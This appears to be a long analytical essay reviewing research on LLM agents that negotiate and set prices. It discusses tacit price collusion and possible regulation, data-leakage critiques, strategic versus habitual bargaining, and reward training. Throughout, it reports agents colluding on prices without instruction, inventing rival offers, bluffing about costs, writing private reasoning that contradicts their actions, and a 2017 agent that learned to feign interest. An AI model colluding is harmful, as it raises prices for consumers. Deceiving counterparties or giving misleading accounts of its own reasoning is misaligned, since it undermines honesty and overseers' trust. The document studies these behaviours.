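Competition law in the largest economies punishes agreements between firms but mostly permits tacit collusion, partly because lawmakers assumed people would find it hard to sustain. An agent that emails its competitors to propose a minimum price leaves the sort of evidence prosecutors look for. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment left only their prices and private notes, and their owners would have asked them only to make a profit.

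Rules about prompts would miss much of the problem. A ban on telling agents to collude would have allowed both prompts that Fish and colleagues used, including the one that produced near-monopoly profits. Requiring every prompt to forbid collusion might help with some models, but such an instruction raised prices with the small DeepSeek model. A shop owner can't rule out collusion by asking the model, either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, its answer was no.

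Changing what agents earn may work better than warning them. When Garra added a notice to the profit prompt saying that the market was monitored, the average price fell from $1.73 to $1.58, still well above the competitive $1.47. Deducting penalties from the agents' profits lowered the average to $1.51. Adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level lowered it to $1.33, below the competitive price for the new market. Each average comes from only seven runs. The details of a penalty evidently matter, since fines set by another agent lowered the average price by only about 3 cents in the tests with the small DeepSeek model.

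A language model may also write the prompts. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), a language model repeatedly revised the instructions shared by two sellers to improve their results. Total profit didn't rise significantly, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to its monopoly level. Under the revised instructions, sellers were to keep stable discounts relative to each other and avoid ties. The tactic was therefore in the prompt, although no human had put it there. A regulator could read those instructions, unlike a model's weights.

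*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes testing models before companies may use them to set prices. This would catch differences between models that reading the prompt could not reveal. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often so that developers couldn't train for them. Critics could object that simulated markets leave out much of what happens in real ones, and that human managers may lawfully follow a rival's price. The paper replies that the law tolerates this in people only because they find it difficult, whereas agents do it easily. The experiments support the claim about agents only for some models with some prompts.

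A certificate for a model alone would therefore mean little. DeepSeek-V3.1 would probably pass with the undercutting prompt and fail with the profit prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 could look nearly monopolistic or fairly competitive depending on its rivals. A useful test would have to combine the model with the prompt its owner intends to use and the competitors it is likely to face. Companies would also have to retest after changing the prompt, which would be a nuisance, but these results suggest that changing one sentence can matter as much as changing the model.

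Regulators would also have to decide whom to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini sellers did the most to raise the price but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that priced just below them. A law that punished only the firm that led the increase would let the firms that gained most from it keep their profits.

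## Whether the model repeats its training data or recognises the experiment

Changing a prompt can show that a tactic depends on the wording, but not what the model draws on when it responds. Sceptics who attribute the tactic to training data offer two explanations. The model may be reproducing haggling it has read, or it may recognise a known experiment and act out the result that researchers expect.

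A model could repeat haggling from its training data without having read any study of bargaining, so it need not be recognising an experiment. A tactic learned from haggling text should appear wherever an agent sells things, whereas one that depends on recognising an experiment may disappear in a real shop, where nothing resembles a published study. Junprung's card sale resembles a scene at a convention more than any famous experiment, so its seller probably had little to recognise.

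### Fourteen models asked to name a game

The fullest argument about recognition concerns a game without prices. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) gave a group of 24 agents a list of ten letters. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its own last five rounds, but its prompt didn't mention a group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter, and the researchers called this convention emergent.

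In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that this result could not be distinguished from data leakage, in which a model has already seen the test material during training. Social scientists have written a great deal about coordination games, in which players gain by making the same choice. An agent trained on that literature might just be reproducing the behaviour described there.

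To test the models' knowledge of the game, Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules and questioned each one ten times. They asked whether the game resembled any model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how play would converge. Most models identified a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted how play would converge. In the paper's sample answer, GPT-4.1 identified a coordination game but not the "naming game", the experiment that the study had adapted.

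A recognition test like this measures what a model can say about a game, not what knowledge it uses when it plays. Asking for a theory also encourages the model to find one. And a model needn't have read about coordination games to recommend repeating a choice that has just earned 100 points, because the rules in the prompt give it enough reason to. The test therefore shows only that leakage could explain the convention. The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that the agents' behaviour looks the same under either explanation, and the reply focused on that claim.

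### The reply

Flint Ashery and colleagues first asked eight models, five times each, whether their opponent was a single player or a whole population, and the models always answered that it was a single player. An agent that assumes it has one partner is unlikely to be acting out a published result about populations.

They also argued that the models' own advice would prevent a group from agreeing if agents followed it rigidly, because different pairs would stick to different letters. If there are only two letters, and agents always repeat their choice after a match and switch after a mismatch, then matching pairs keep their letter and mismatched pairs swap letters, so the number of agents using each letter never changes. In their second round, Llama 3.1 agents came close to this rule, repeating after 99.4% of successes and switching after 97.3% of failures. The group's agreement must therefore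 have come from the exceptions and from how agents used longer histories, neither of which is covered by the advice to repeat what works.

In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues next cite experiments with committed minorities. Once a group had settled on one letter, they added agents that always used another. If there were enough of these agents, everyone else switched. The share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67%, a majority, with Llama 2. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that a model following a script would have kept the established letter. The switch rules out a fixed script but not leaked knowledge, since an agent that knew about coordination games would also change its letter after failing repeatedly. Leaked knowledge is a harder explanation to defend for some Llama 3.1 groups, which abandoned a letter that everyone was using when no committed agents were present, because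 no textbook recommends doing so.

The best evidence in the reply is collective bias, a preference that agents don't show when tested alone. With no history, Llama 3.1 agents chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third round they chose M 56.3% of the time, and groups went on to favour it. The model wasn't acting out a known result, because no published study could have shown that M should win. Something in its training may still have caused the preference, such as the words that usually appear near each letter in ordinary text.

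Barrie and Törnberg also complained that the simulation's code made agreement trivial because it kept only the last word on which a pair had matched. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that this rule is a standard part of the game, and that agreement within one pair can hinder agreement across the group, since each agent's next partner may have settled on a different word.

### Which replies apply to haggling

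Flint Ashery and colleagues chose their game because a player can't work out which letter to pick from knowing the literature. That defence doesn't work for a high opening price, because negotiation manuals have recommended one for years. The point about partners doesn't help either, because a haggling agent is correct to assume it faces one opponent, and everything in its training data about two-party bargaining applies.

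A model's adjustments to the other side are more useful evidence, but they are not conclusive. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The models often tried to work out what kind of opponent they faced and adjusted their play. A model that adjusted its selling price to each buyer would likewise not be reciting a stock answer. It could still be following advice from its training data, because negotiation books also explain how to size up a buyer.

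Collective bias suggests a better test, which is to look for habits that no manual recommends. Some of Bianchi and colleagues' GPT-4 buyers responded to a seller's price by offering more, and they can't have been copying expert advice or reproducing a famous result. The test doesn't help with the disputed tactic, though, because every manual describes it.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also point out in their reply that a model may recognise a game and still follow the prompt literally, without drawing on what it has read. The same is true of bargaining. They concede that this is difficult to test conclusively, so neither sceptics nor believers can establish whether recall caused the behaviour just by checking whether the model can name the game.

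In a footnote, Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that in informal tests in early 2024, most models, when asked, said they had based their choices on the existing literature. This matters more for bargaining than for conventions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) explains that if both players are purely self-interested, the proposer should keep $9.99 of $10 and offer one cent, but that people most often propose an even split and usually reject very lopsided ones. A model trained on this literature could reproduce either answer. If it offers $5, it may be imitating fair people or repeating a finding about them.

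These tests weren't systematic, and a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong. But the concern is serious for any experiment that involves dividing a fixed sum, including the $100 game Bianchi and colleagues used to test their cunning and desperate personas. It is less serious for the sale of a trading card.

### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) measures how common the problem is. PIMMUR stands for six criteria that, according to the paper, a simulation of human society should meet. The version dated September 2026 applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers. The two criteria that bear on bargaining are that agents should be unaware of what the experiment is about and that prompts shouldn't push them toward the expected result.

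In the audit, six recent models read each study's original instructions and tried to identify the experiment. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases. The same models also judged whether the instructions contained anything that steered agents toward the result, and flagged 50.6% of them. The audit also gives figures for each type of study.

| Type of study | Number of studies | Experiment recognised | Prompt flagged as steering |
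|---|---|---|---|
| Division games, such as the ultimatum game | 16 | 95.2% | 45.2% |
| Negotiation in a realistic setting | 26 | 54.3% | 45.7% |
| Markets and prices | 33 | 62.2% | 57.8% |
| All types | 576 | 65.2% | 50.6% |

The models recognised division games almost every time and negotiations only about half the time. A study fails the audit if at least three of the six models recognise it. Every division game with usable prompts failed, while 52.2% of the negotiation studies passed. Haggling over a card or a lamp counts as negotiation, so the objection that agents are acting out a famous experiment is much weaker there than for division games.

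Even the 54.3% for negotiation probably overstates the problem. The audit's question told each model to forget the earlier instructions, say whether they replicated a social experiment, and name the phenomenon "that the user is studying on you". A model that has just read offers and counteroffers, and is then told that it is being studied, can work out that the topic is negotiation without remembering any study. The audit also required an accurate account of the mechanism, but a model could often infer that from the negotiation prompt too. Asking the same question after a shop's ordinary instructions to its sales agent would show how much of the 54.3% comes from the question.

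The figure for steering is also rough, because the six model judges disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27%. On 33 simulations that people had also judged, the models' average agreement with the human verdict was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models and people differed partly because the models tended to treat assigned personality traits as steering, while the human judges accepted them.

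The paper argues that the problem of models recognising experiments is getting worse as models improve. In a pilot review of 39 papers, older models such as GPT-4o recognised 50.8% of experiments. The claim is plausible, since a more capable model should be better at spotting what a prompt is for, but this figure and the one for newer models come from different sets of papers, so they don't establish a trend.

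The audit's criteria apply to studies that draw conclusions about people, not to research on how machines behave, which includes much of the work on bargaining agents. If a company wants to know how its agent will haggle, it doesn't matter that the agent is unlike a person. But the company still has a problem if the agent recognises a test and behaves differently with customers.

### Reruns with the cues removed

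The same team reran five published simulations after changing the features that had failed the audit. In the first, 30 agents discussed false news stories, and the original prompt told them to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing opinions. Deleting that instruction cut the share of agents that ended up believing the story from 56.1% to 32.8%. In another simulation, 15 agents passed a message along a chain, each told to repeat it "as accurately as possible". Without those words, messages drifted from the original faster, and the drift no longer differed significantly from that of agents told to be inaccurate.

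Nobody ran ablations like these on the card sale. These two show that an instruction had produced much of what was originally reported as social behaviour, but they don't show whether the models recognised the experiments.

The psychologist Fritz Heider theorised that groups of three tend toward balance, for instance when two friends share an enemy. In a simulation of friendships, each agent was told who liked whom and asked whether its opinion of another agent would become positive or negative. Agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. In a rerun, they had to work out the relationships from conversation and could describe their opinions freely, and the share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

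*The PIMMUR Principles* attributes most of this fall to the agents no longer recognising the theory. But the change that hid the theory also removed the list of who liked whom, and an agent can't side with a friend against a common enemy if it doesn't know who the enemies are. A fairer comparison would give agents the full list but no clue to the theory.

The rerun on herd behaviour has the same weakness. Agents changed their answers less often when they had to learn other agents' opinions through conversation instead of from a list, but switching to conversation removed information as well as the resemblance to a classic experiment. The original finding held in the last rerun, where agents joining a social network still produced a few very popular members and many with few friends, even after the researchers stopped telling them how many friends each member had.

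The paper's abstract says that reported effects "often vanish or reverse", which is fair for some of these results but too strong for others, since a third of agents still believed the false news. None of the five simulations involved bargaining, but a 1959 hypnosis study by the psychologist Martin Orne, which the audit cites, suggests a way to test for recognition in haggling. Orne found the effect of interest only among people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Recognition becomes a much better explanation if the sellers that open high are mostly the ones that can name the experiment, and it explains little if sellers open equally high whether or not they can name it.

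### Tracing a tactic to its source

The most direct way to show that a tactic came from the training text is to find it there, but few developers publish that text. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models, so anyone can search it. OpenAI has never released the text that trained the card seller's model. A search would certainly turn up sellers who start high, but that would not show that the model was drawing on them. Searching is more informative for an unusual tactic, where finding nothing would be some evidence, though not proof, that the model had put it together itself.

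Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a particular training passage had counted slightly more, so a researcher could rank passages by how much each one raised the probability of "$50". Researchers at Anthropic applied an approximate version to models with up to 52 billion weights in 2023. The method requires both the weights and the training text, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. A high opening offer may also depend slightly on many thousands of passages, in which case no single passage would stand out in the ranking.

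Barrie and Törnberg also mention the possibility of examining the network's internal activity or measuring how predictable the prompt is to a model. They consider it an open question whether either would help with simulations of this kind.

Researchers can also control what text a model is trained on. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 7 billion weights trained on text that ends in 1913. Neither model's training text should include the ultimatum game, research on anchoring or any other bargaining experiment from the past 90 years. Both probably include a lot about haggling, which is far older than experiments on it.

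Testing such a model could therefore separate the sceptics' two explanations. The card sale would have to be rewritten without Pokémon, which the model's training text doesn't mention. If the model then opened high, it couldn't be recognising a modern experiment, but it could have learned the tactic from old stories about markets. To test whether a model can arrive at the tactic without having read about it, researchers would also have to remove descriptions of haggling from the training text. That is much harder than choosing a cutoff date, because haggling turns up in novels, court records and travel books, often without being named.

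Nobody appears to have tested either model on bargaining yet, and neither is ideal for it. The larger model has some modern knowledge, including details of the Second World War, and Levine and colleagues used Claude models to train it in conversation, which they admit shapes its behaviour anachronistically. Luo and colleagues were stricter, and allowed their model's training answers to use only words from the historical source, apart from a short list of common ones. But their model got only 27.9% of the questions right on a hard multiple-choice science test, where guessing would earn about 25%, so a low opening offer from it might simply mean that it had misunderstood the task.

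Models trained only on old text may improve quickly. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect enough old text to train a model on the level of GPT-3.5, the family used for the card seller. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text. Having both twins haggle over the same sale would show what modern text adds, although their training texts differ in quality as well as date.

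An easier method is to use experiments that appeared after the model's training data ends, because the model can't have memorised their results. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) does this with three families of experiments. In one family, three parties bargain over assets whose value to each party is private. The paper acknowledges that the model can still draw on older research, so this method doesn't guard against recall of earlier bargaining findings.

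Barrie and Törnberg propose inventing a game that the model has definitely never seen. They doubt that disguising a familiar game would work, and later evidence supports this doubt. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) rewrote the rules of tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game of taking objects from piles, so that they looked different but allowed exactly the same moves. Each model played 100 games under each set of rules. The models' results barely changed, and they often named the hidden game in their reasoning.

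The researchers take the stable results as a sign that the models work out moves during play instead of recalling them. That may be right, but they also point out that once a model has recognised a game, nobody can rule out that it is using remembered positions. Replacing the card with an unfamiliar object and the money with tokens probably wouldn't stop a model from recognising that it is haggling. An invented game would need a structure in which the usual haggling moves lose money, but its results would then be harder to apply to ordinary sales.

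### Economics students and the ultimatum game

People also bring what they have read into experiments. In *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?*, Carter and Irons (1991) had students play the ultimatum game and found that economics students behaved more like the self-interested players in economic theory. Barrie and Törnberg cite this as a human form of data leakage, though they mistakenly describe the experiment as a coordination game. The error is small, but the comparison is more relevant to bargaining because the experiment used the ultimatum game.

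The comparison holds only if the students learned their behaviour from economics, and researchers disagree about that. Carter and Irons, quoted in Frey and Meier (2003), concluded that economists are "born, not made", meaning that self-interested students choose the subject. Frank and colleagues found that economics majors betrayed their partners in 60.4% of prisoner's dilemma choices, against 38.8% for other students. They also present preliminary evidence that training contributes to such differences. In *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024) followed students through four economics courses and found no discernible effect on self-interest.

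In *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, Ifcher and Zarghamee found that even brief exposure to the assumptions of textbook economics made people behave more selfishly. This is a closer human parallel to a prompt, and it makes it unsurprising that a line in a system prompt can change an agent's prices.

An agent that learned to make high opening offers from old haggling stories is still making high opening offers, just as an economics student who offers $1 of $10 is still being selfish if she learned the reasoning in a lecture.

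Recognition is different because it affects whether the behaviour will carry over to other settings. Suppose the student offers $1 only because she recognises the ultimatum game and thinks a good economist should. Her offer is real, but it would be a poor guide to how she splits a restaurant bill.

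## Whether the agent is acting strategically or out of habit

A tactic is strategic if the agent changes it to serve its goal when its incentives, information or opponent change, and habitual if the agent keeps using it after it stops serving that goal. An agent that learned from old haggling stories to open with a high price may still use that tactic strategically.

A single high opening price doesn't show whether an agent is acting strategically or out of habit. An agent that asks $50 for a lamp may be leaving room for concessions, or it may ask $50 every time. A test can distinguish the two if a high opening price gives the seller no advantage. For example, the agent could be told that the buyer will spend at most $40 and can only accept or refuse. A strategic agent would then ask for slightly less than $40, while one acting out of habit would still ask for $50.

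An agent can also respond to new information in a way that hurts it. If the seller hears about the $40 limit and drops its price to $25 to suit the buyer's budget, it is reacting to the information rather than repeating a habit, but the reaction isn't strategic because it costs the seller almost $15. Much of the evidence against strategic bargaining comes from cases like this.

### Car sellers who knew what the buyer wanted

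In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, two agents had to agree on ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, warranty and delivery date. The researchers gave each agent random private weights for the terms and scored the final contract from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal). In some runs, they gave one or both agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A seller with that list should be able to do better, for example by giving up a colour it doesn't care about in return for a higher price.

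The agents, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, clearly understood the list. Before any offer, one buyer noted that the seller wanted a high price, preferred sedans and liked annual service, and that the trade-in and down payment were "areas I can push on". But when only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's loss is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the seller gained. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained the same amount and the seller again did no better.

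In the transcripts, when buyers and sellers wanted different options, such as different models or interiors, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior sold at about the same price as sellers that kept it, so they got nothing in return.

This happened even though the list came with advice on how to use it, including "Their CRITICAL items = YOUR leverage". By contrast, the sellers that Takenami and colleagues told to open above a target price followed that instruction well. Prompting is evidently a more reliable way to set a number than to set a plan that takes many turns. Requiring each informed agent to plan by writing down what it would concede and demand before every offer didn't help either. Failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the contracts were no more efficient. In one exchange, the proposals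 made sense individually but made no progress together: the buyer offered a change in the down payment for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller answered with free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

Across 123 sedan deals, the final price followed the first price named. It barely varied with how much price mattered to either agent, although an agent that gives price little weight should be willing to concede on it in exchange for something else. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, but the model's estimate of a sedan's price could also have guided both the first and final prices. The prompt also used "around $35k" as an example of how to phrase an offer, so some opening prices may have come from the instructions.

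Both agents' prompts included the line "Making a deal is important!", which could explain soft bargaining in general, but not why the Qwen sellers conceded more than the Qwen buyers.

### Strong and weak positions in a house sale

The final prices in *LLM Rationalis?* suggest that GPT-4.1-nano, which opened high from both strong and weak positions, was acting out of habit. The seller of the house could go no lower than $225,000 and the buyer no higher than $235,000. In the runs where agents also had details of the house, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 whether the seller was in no hurry or had to sell in a recession.

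The reasoning model o4-mini did change its behaviour, but in the wrong direction. Its median price was $226,300 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when the seller was weak. A buyer with many other houses to choose from also paid $235,000, its maximum. Each model played both sides, so these prices reflect poor judgement by buyers as well as sellers.

The paper's best-known claim, that models anchor at the extremes, is harder to assess, and the final prices are safer evidence. The paper reports that buyers anchored at $225,000 in most conditions. But the printed prompts for both strong and weak buyers include the sentence "Your target price is $225,000", so a buyer that offers this amount may be using the number it was given. The paper's "anchor" is also the centre of a curve fitted to all of one side's offers, which need not be the first offer. On this measure, human buyers anchored at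 $230,500 and human sellers at $229,500, which would be odd as opening prices because the buyers' figure is higher than the sellers'.

Invented outside offers made up 7% of the tactics that the researchers identified in o4-mini's negotiations, compared with 3% for people. A false rival bid can be a shrewd move for an agent with no real alternative, and a strategic agent would use it mainly then. The paper reports that agents instead invented offers more often when they had no details about the house or recent sales nearby. They may have made up offers because they had no facts to cite.

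The paper also concludes that better models don't negotiate better. All four models tested were small OpenAI models, so this is weak evidence about the largest models and no evidence about those released since.

### Prices that moved with patience

Deng and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2024 with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model that is now long out of date. They compared its prices with a theory of bargaining that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. In the theory, two sides who know each other's limits take turns making offers, and delay makes a deal worth less to both. A discount factor between 0 and 1 measures each side's patience. At 0.9, a gain is worth 90% as much if it arrives one round later. If the seller makes the first offer, its share of the gains should be:

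(1 − *δ*ᵦ) / (1 − *δ*ₛ*δ*ᵦ)

Here *δ*ₛ is the seller's discount factor and *δ*ᵦ is the buyer's. If both are 0.9, the lamp seller should get 53% of the $20 gain, for a price of about $30.50. If the buyer's factor falls to 0.4, the seller should get 94% and the price should be $38.75, because a less patient buyer will pay more to settle sooner.

The formula doesn't include the seller's minimum price or the buyer's maximum, so the seller's share should stay the same when the seller's minimum changes. Deng and colleagues found that it roughly did, and took this as a match with theory. But agents that always split the difference would also produce a constant share. The researchers inferred discount factors from the prices instead of assigning them to the agents, which made a good fit easier to get. Their result on information is stronger evidence of strategy, because a fixed habit of splitting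 the difference wouldn't produce it. When the buyer knew the seller's minimum but the seller didn't know the buyer's maximum, the seller's advantage from going first shrank considerably, unless the two limits were far apart.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, told agents the buyer's and seller's discount factors and compared the outcomes with predictions made in advance. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated the quantity and total price of a supply contract. When the buyer was impatient (0.4) and the seller patient (0.9), theory predicted that the buyer would get 13% of the gains, but buyers got 40%. When the discount factors were reversed, the prediction was 91% and buyers got 71%. The agents therefore responded to patience in the predicted direction, but their splits were much closer to even than theory predicted. They also settled faster when delay cost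 the buyer more, in 2.6 rounds on average instead of 3.4, although theory predicted a deal in one or two.

### Opening offers and private information

Each of Liang and Xu's buyers also knew whether customers would want about 80 units of the product or about 40, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. Buyers that opened the negotiation asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Theory also predicts that a buyer's opening request will change with its information, but this match is weak evidence of strategy, because a buyer that simply orders what it expects to sell would do the same.

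Sellers that opened proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint of 80 and 40. They had no private information, so their offers had less reason to vary. In theory, a seller should open with an offer that a buyer with high demand will accept and a buyer with low demand will refuse, because it can then tell which buyer it is facing. An order of about 60 units suits neither buyer. The sellers followed a rule of thumb, averaging the two possibilities, even though a better move was available.

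A more demanding test is whether buyers with high demand pose as buyers with low demand, since a seller that knows how much a buyer stands to gain will charge more. Liang and Xu had another language model label the buyers' messages and private notes. On average, buyers with high demand posed as the other type in 13.8% of their turns, compared with 1.3% for buyers with low demand. That difference is consistent with strategic concealment. In theory, however, buyers should hide high demand most when they are impatient and the seller is patient, and they hid it least in that condition, in 9.2% of turns. The agents seem to have used the tactic without adapting it to the conditions where it matters most.

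Some flagship models also have costly habits. As a seller, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max mostly answered offers by asking for its production cost plus a margin. It kept about 9% of the gains against buyers using the same model and 27% against buyers from OpenAI and Google.

### Agents that knew both limits

The best recent evidence of strategy comes from Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*. They tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and varied only what the agents knew. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of one item. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own payoff and said there was no extra reward for fairness or agreement, but named no tactics. In one condition the agents knew only that a profitable price existed, and in another they knew both sides' price limits exactly.

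In the shortest version, one agent named a price and the other could only accept or reject it. An agent that knows the other's limit should then ask for nearly everything. GPT-5.1 did, as its sellers' average share of the gains in completed deals shows:

| Version of the game | Seller goes first | Buyer goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Two messages, limits hidden | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| Two messages, limits known | 97.3% | 0.4% |
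| Six messages, limits known | 74.5% | 32.6% |

The same model, with the same role and goal, took almost everything or almost nothing depending on what each side knew and who went first. With all ten models, sellers that went first in the two-message game gained more when both sides knew both limits. They also gained more when only the seller knew both limits, which had not helped the car sellers.

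The two-message game with known limits is effectively the ultimatum game, so the models may have been repeating the textbook answer. Their behaviour is still strategic, because they changed their prices when the information changed.

The six-message game is harder. There is no penalty for delay, and the agent that goes first also gets the last chance to make an offer, so in theory it can hold out and still take nearly everything. Grok 4.7 sellers came close, taking 98.7% when they went first. GPT-5.1 partly exploited the deadline. When limits were known, it made an offer at the last opportunity in 17 of 30 negotiations, and in 13 of those 17 it demanded more than it had before. When limits were hidden, it made such an offer in only 5 of 30 and raised its demand in 2 of them. Hagglers ordinarily lower their demands toward the end, so imitation of market scenes is a poor explanation for these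 increases.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reached very lopsided deals in the two-message game and nearly even ones in the six-message game. It may have looked only a step or two ahead, or it may lean toward even splits whenever the other side can reply. These results don't show which explanation is right.

More information could also lead agents to overreach. In an auction where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one secret price, sellers running on every model set higher markups over their costs when they knew everyone's limits, and many asking prices then exceeded the bids. Agents running on Opus 5.5 realised 94.6% of the available gains when they knew only how buyers and sellers ranked, but 64.1% when they knew the exact figures. Each seller would have benefited from asking for more if the buyers hadn't lowered their bids at the same time.

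### Why the experiments disagree

A model's age does not fully explain whether it acts strategically. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is the oldest model in any of these experiments, yet its prices responded to information, while GPT-5.1 and both models in the car experiment date from 2025. Age could still explain the contrast between the house sale, which involves small, older models, and the experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, who tested some of the strongest current ones.

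The task probably explains more. When an agent is bargaining over one price and knows the other side's limit, it can read the best offer almost directly off the prompt. An agent selling a car had to trade ten terms against one another over many turns, and it knew only the order of the buyer's priorities, not the buyer's limit. Erdogan and colleagues also ran a trading game with up to ten goods, where knowing exact values instead of rankings raised the total gains with nine of the ten models. So agents can use detailed information in complicated deals. However, that result concerns the two sides' combined gains, and the game's prompt included a six-step procedure for choosing offers.

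Prompts also differ in how much of the strategy they supply. Liang and Xu's prompt gave agents the payoff formulas, and Deng and colleagues' prompt described its agents as aggressive and completely rational. The bargaining prompt in *Who Should Know What?* is the most useful of these for the dispute over unscripted tactics because it states the payoff and leaves the tactics to the agent.

On this evidence, agents often bargain strategically when a short calculation gives the best move, but default to midpoints, quoted numbers and accommodation when the best move requires a plan. The seller in the Pokémon card sale ran on a much weaker model, didn't know the buyer's limit and had no payoff formula, so habit more likely explains its $50 opening.

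### Whether written reasoning shows intent

Agents often explain their tactics, for example by noting that they are leaving room to negotiate. These explanations are better evidence of strategy when they come before the offer, because a language model writes its reply in order and reasoning can shape an offer only if it comes first. Deng and colleagues had agents explain their strategy before each message. The reply forms in the supply-contract experiment and in Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining game put the decision first and the private reasoning last, so those notes may be justifications written afterwards.

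In the bargaining game, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing offer in 13 of 270 negotiations. In 11 of those 13, it wrote that it should reject the offer, so anyone who read only its explanation would have got the decision wrong. For example, one buyer, for whom the item was worth $41.40, accepted a price of $55 and then calculated in its notes that it would lose $13.60 and should refuse.

Reasoning written before an offer is better evidence of strategy than an explanation given afterward, and Fish and colleagues showed that replacing a pricing agent's written plan changes its prices. But the car sellers also reasoned before making offers, and although their notes described the buyer accurately, they made concessions without getting anything in return. The prompt can also make notes sound strategic. Deng and colleagues told agents to refer to their goals and principles when explaining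 their strategy, which an agent can do whether or not a goal is guiding its price. Even a confident explanation can contain bad arithmetic. One of Liang and Xu's buyers offered $2,400 for goods that it could expect to resell for about $2,161, and explained that this left a small profit.

An agent's private note is more convincing evidence of strategy when its later behaviour fits the note. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of $22.40 received an offer of $25 and replied that this was below its cost. In its private note, the seller recorded a profit of $2.60 at that price and added that it should push higher. This looks like a deliberate bluff, and it partly worked, since the buyer wrote in its next note that the seller's cost was above $25. The buyer then made a final offer of $26, which the seller could accept for a profit of $3.60 or reject for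 nothing. The seller rejected it, saying that $26 was below its cost.

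## Bargaining tactics learned through reward

Unlike prompt editing, reward training changes the model's weights and keeps the prompt the same. If an agent makes modest opening offers before training and aggressive ones afterwards, under identical instructions, the wording alone can't explain the difference. Reward training is therefore a cleaner test of emergence than a single transcript, although the trained agent may be responding to something in the prompt that the untrained agent ignored. Unscripted tactics can also appear without reward training, as they did in the agents that kept prices high in simulated markets.

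### Negotiate, score, strengthen

The training repeats three steps: the agent negotiates, a program scores the result, and the training method adjusts the weights to make the choices in high-scoring negotiations more likely. For a buyer, a simple reward is the share of the available gains that it captured:

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / (*B* − *C*)

Here *B* is the buyer's maximum, *C* is the seller's minimum and *P* is the agreed price. No deal scores zero.

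Suppose a buyer in training negotiates for the lamp four times. It can pay at most $40, and the seller will accept no less than $20. The buyer pays $36, $30 and $24 in three negotiations and fails to agree in the fourth, so its rewards are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0, with an average of 0.375. Training makes the messages in the two above-average negotiations, at $30 and $24, more likely and the messages in the other two less likely. The reward formula doesn't include opening offers, and the method doesn't identify which message led to the reward. But if low opening offers appear more often in high-scoring negotiations, they become more frequent over thousands of negotiations.

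### Books, hats and balls

The best-known early result came from Facebook's AI laboratory, where Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a model to divide a few books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points. The model sometimes asked for items worth nothing to it and later gave them up as if making a concession. In *Deal or No Deal?*, the researchers wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design".

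In the paper's example, the agent valued only the two hats. It offered the human the ball in return for everything else, including four books that were worthless to the agent. When the human refused, the agent asked for just the hats and let the human have the rest. The agent scored 10 and the human scored 6.

Unlike current models, this one wasn't pretrained on web text. It learned to negotiate from 5,808 dialogues between paid crowd workers, so researchers can check its training text. Lewis and colleagues describe the workers as "generally honest" but don't report how often they feigned interest. The workers had some reason to bluff, because they were instructed to try hard for points and earned a bonus for a perfect score. But the agent could have learned the wording of a bluff from honest dialogues. A worker who really wanted the books could have made the same opening demand, which misleads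 only when the speaker doesn't value them.

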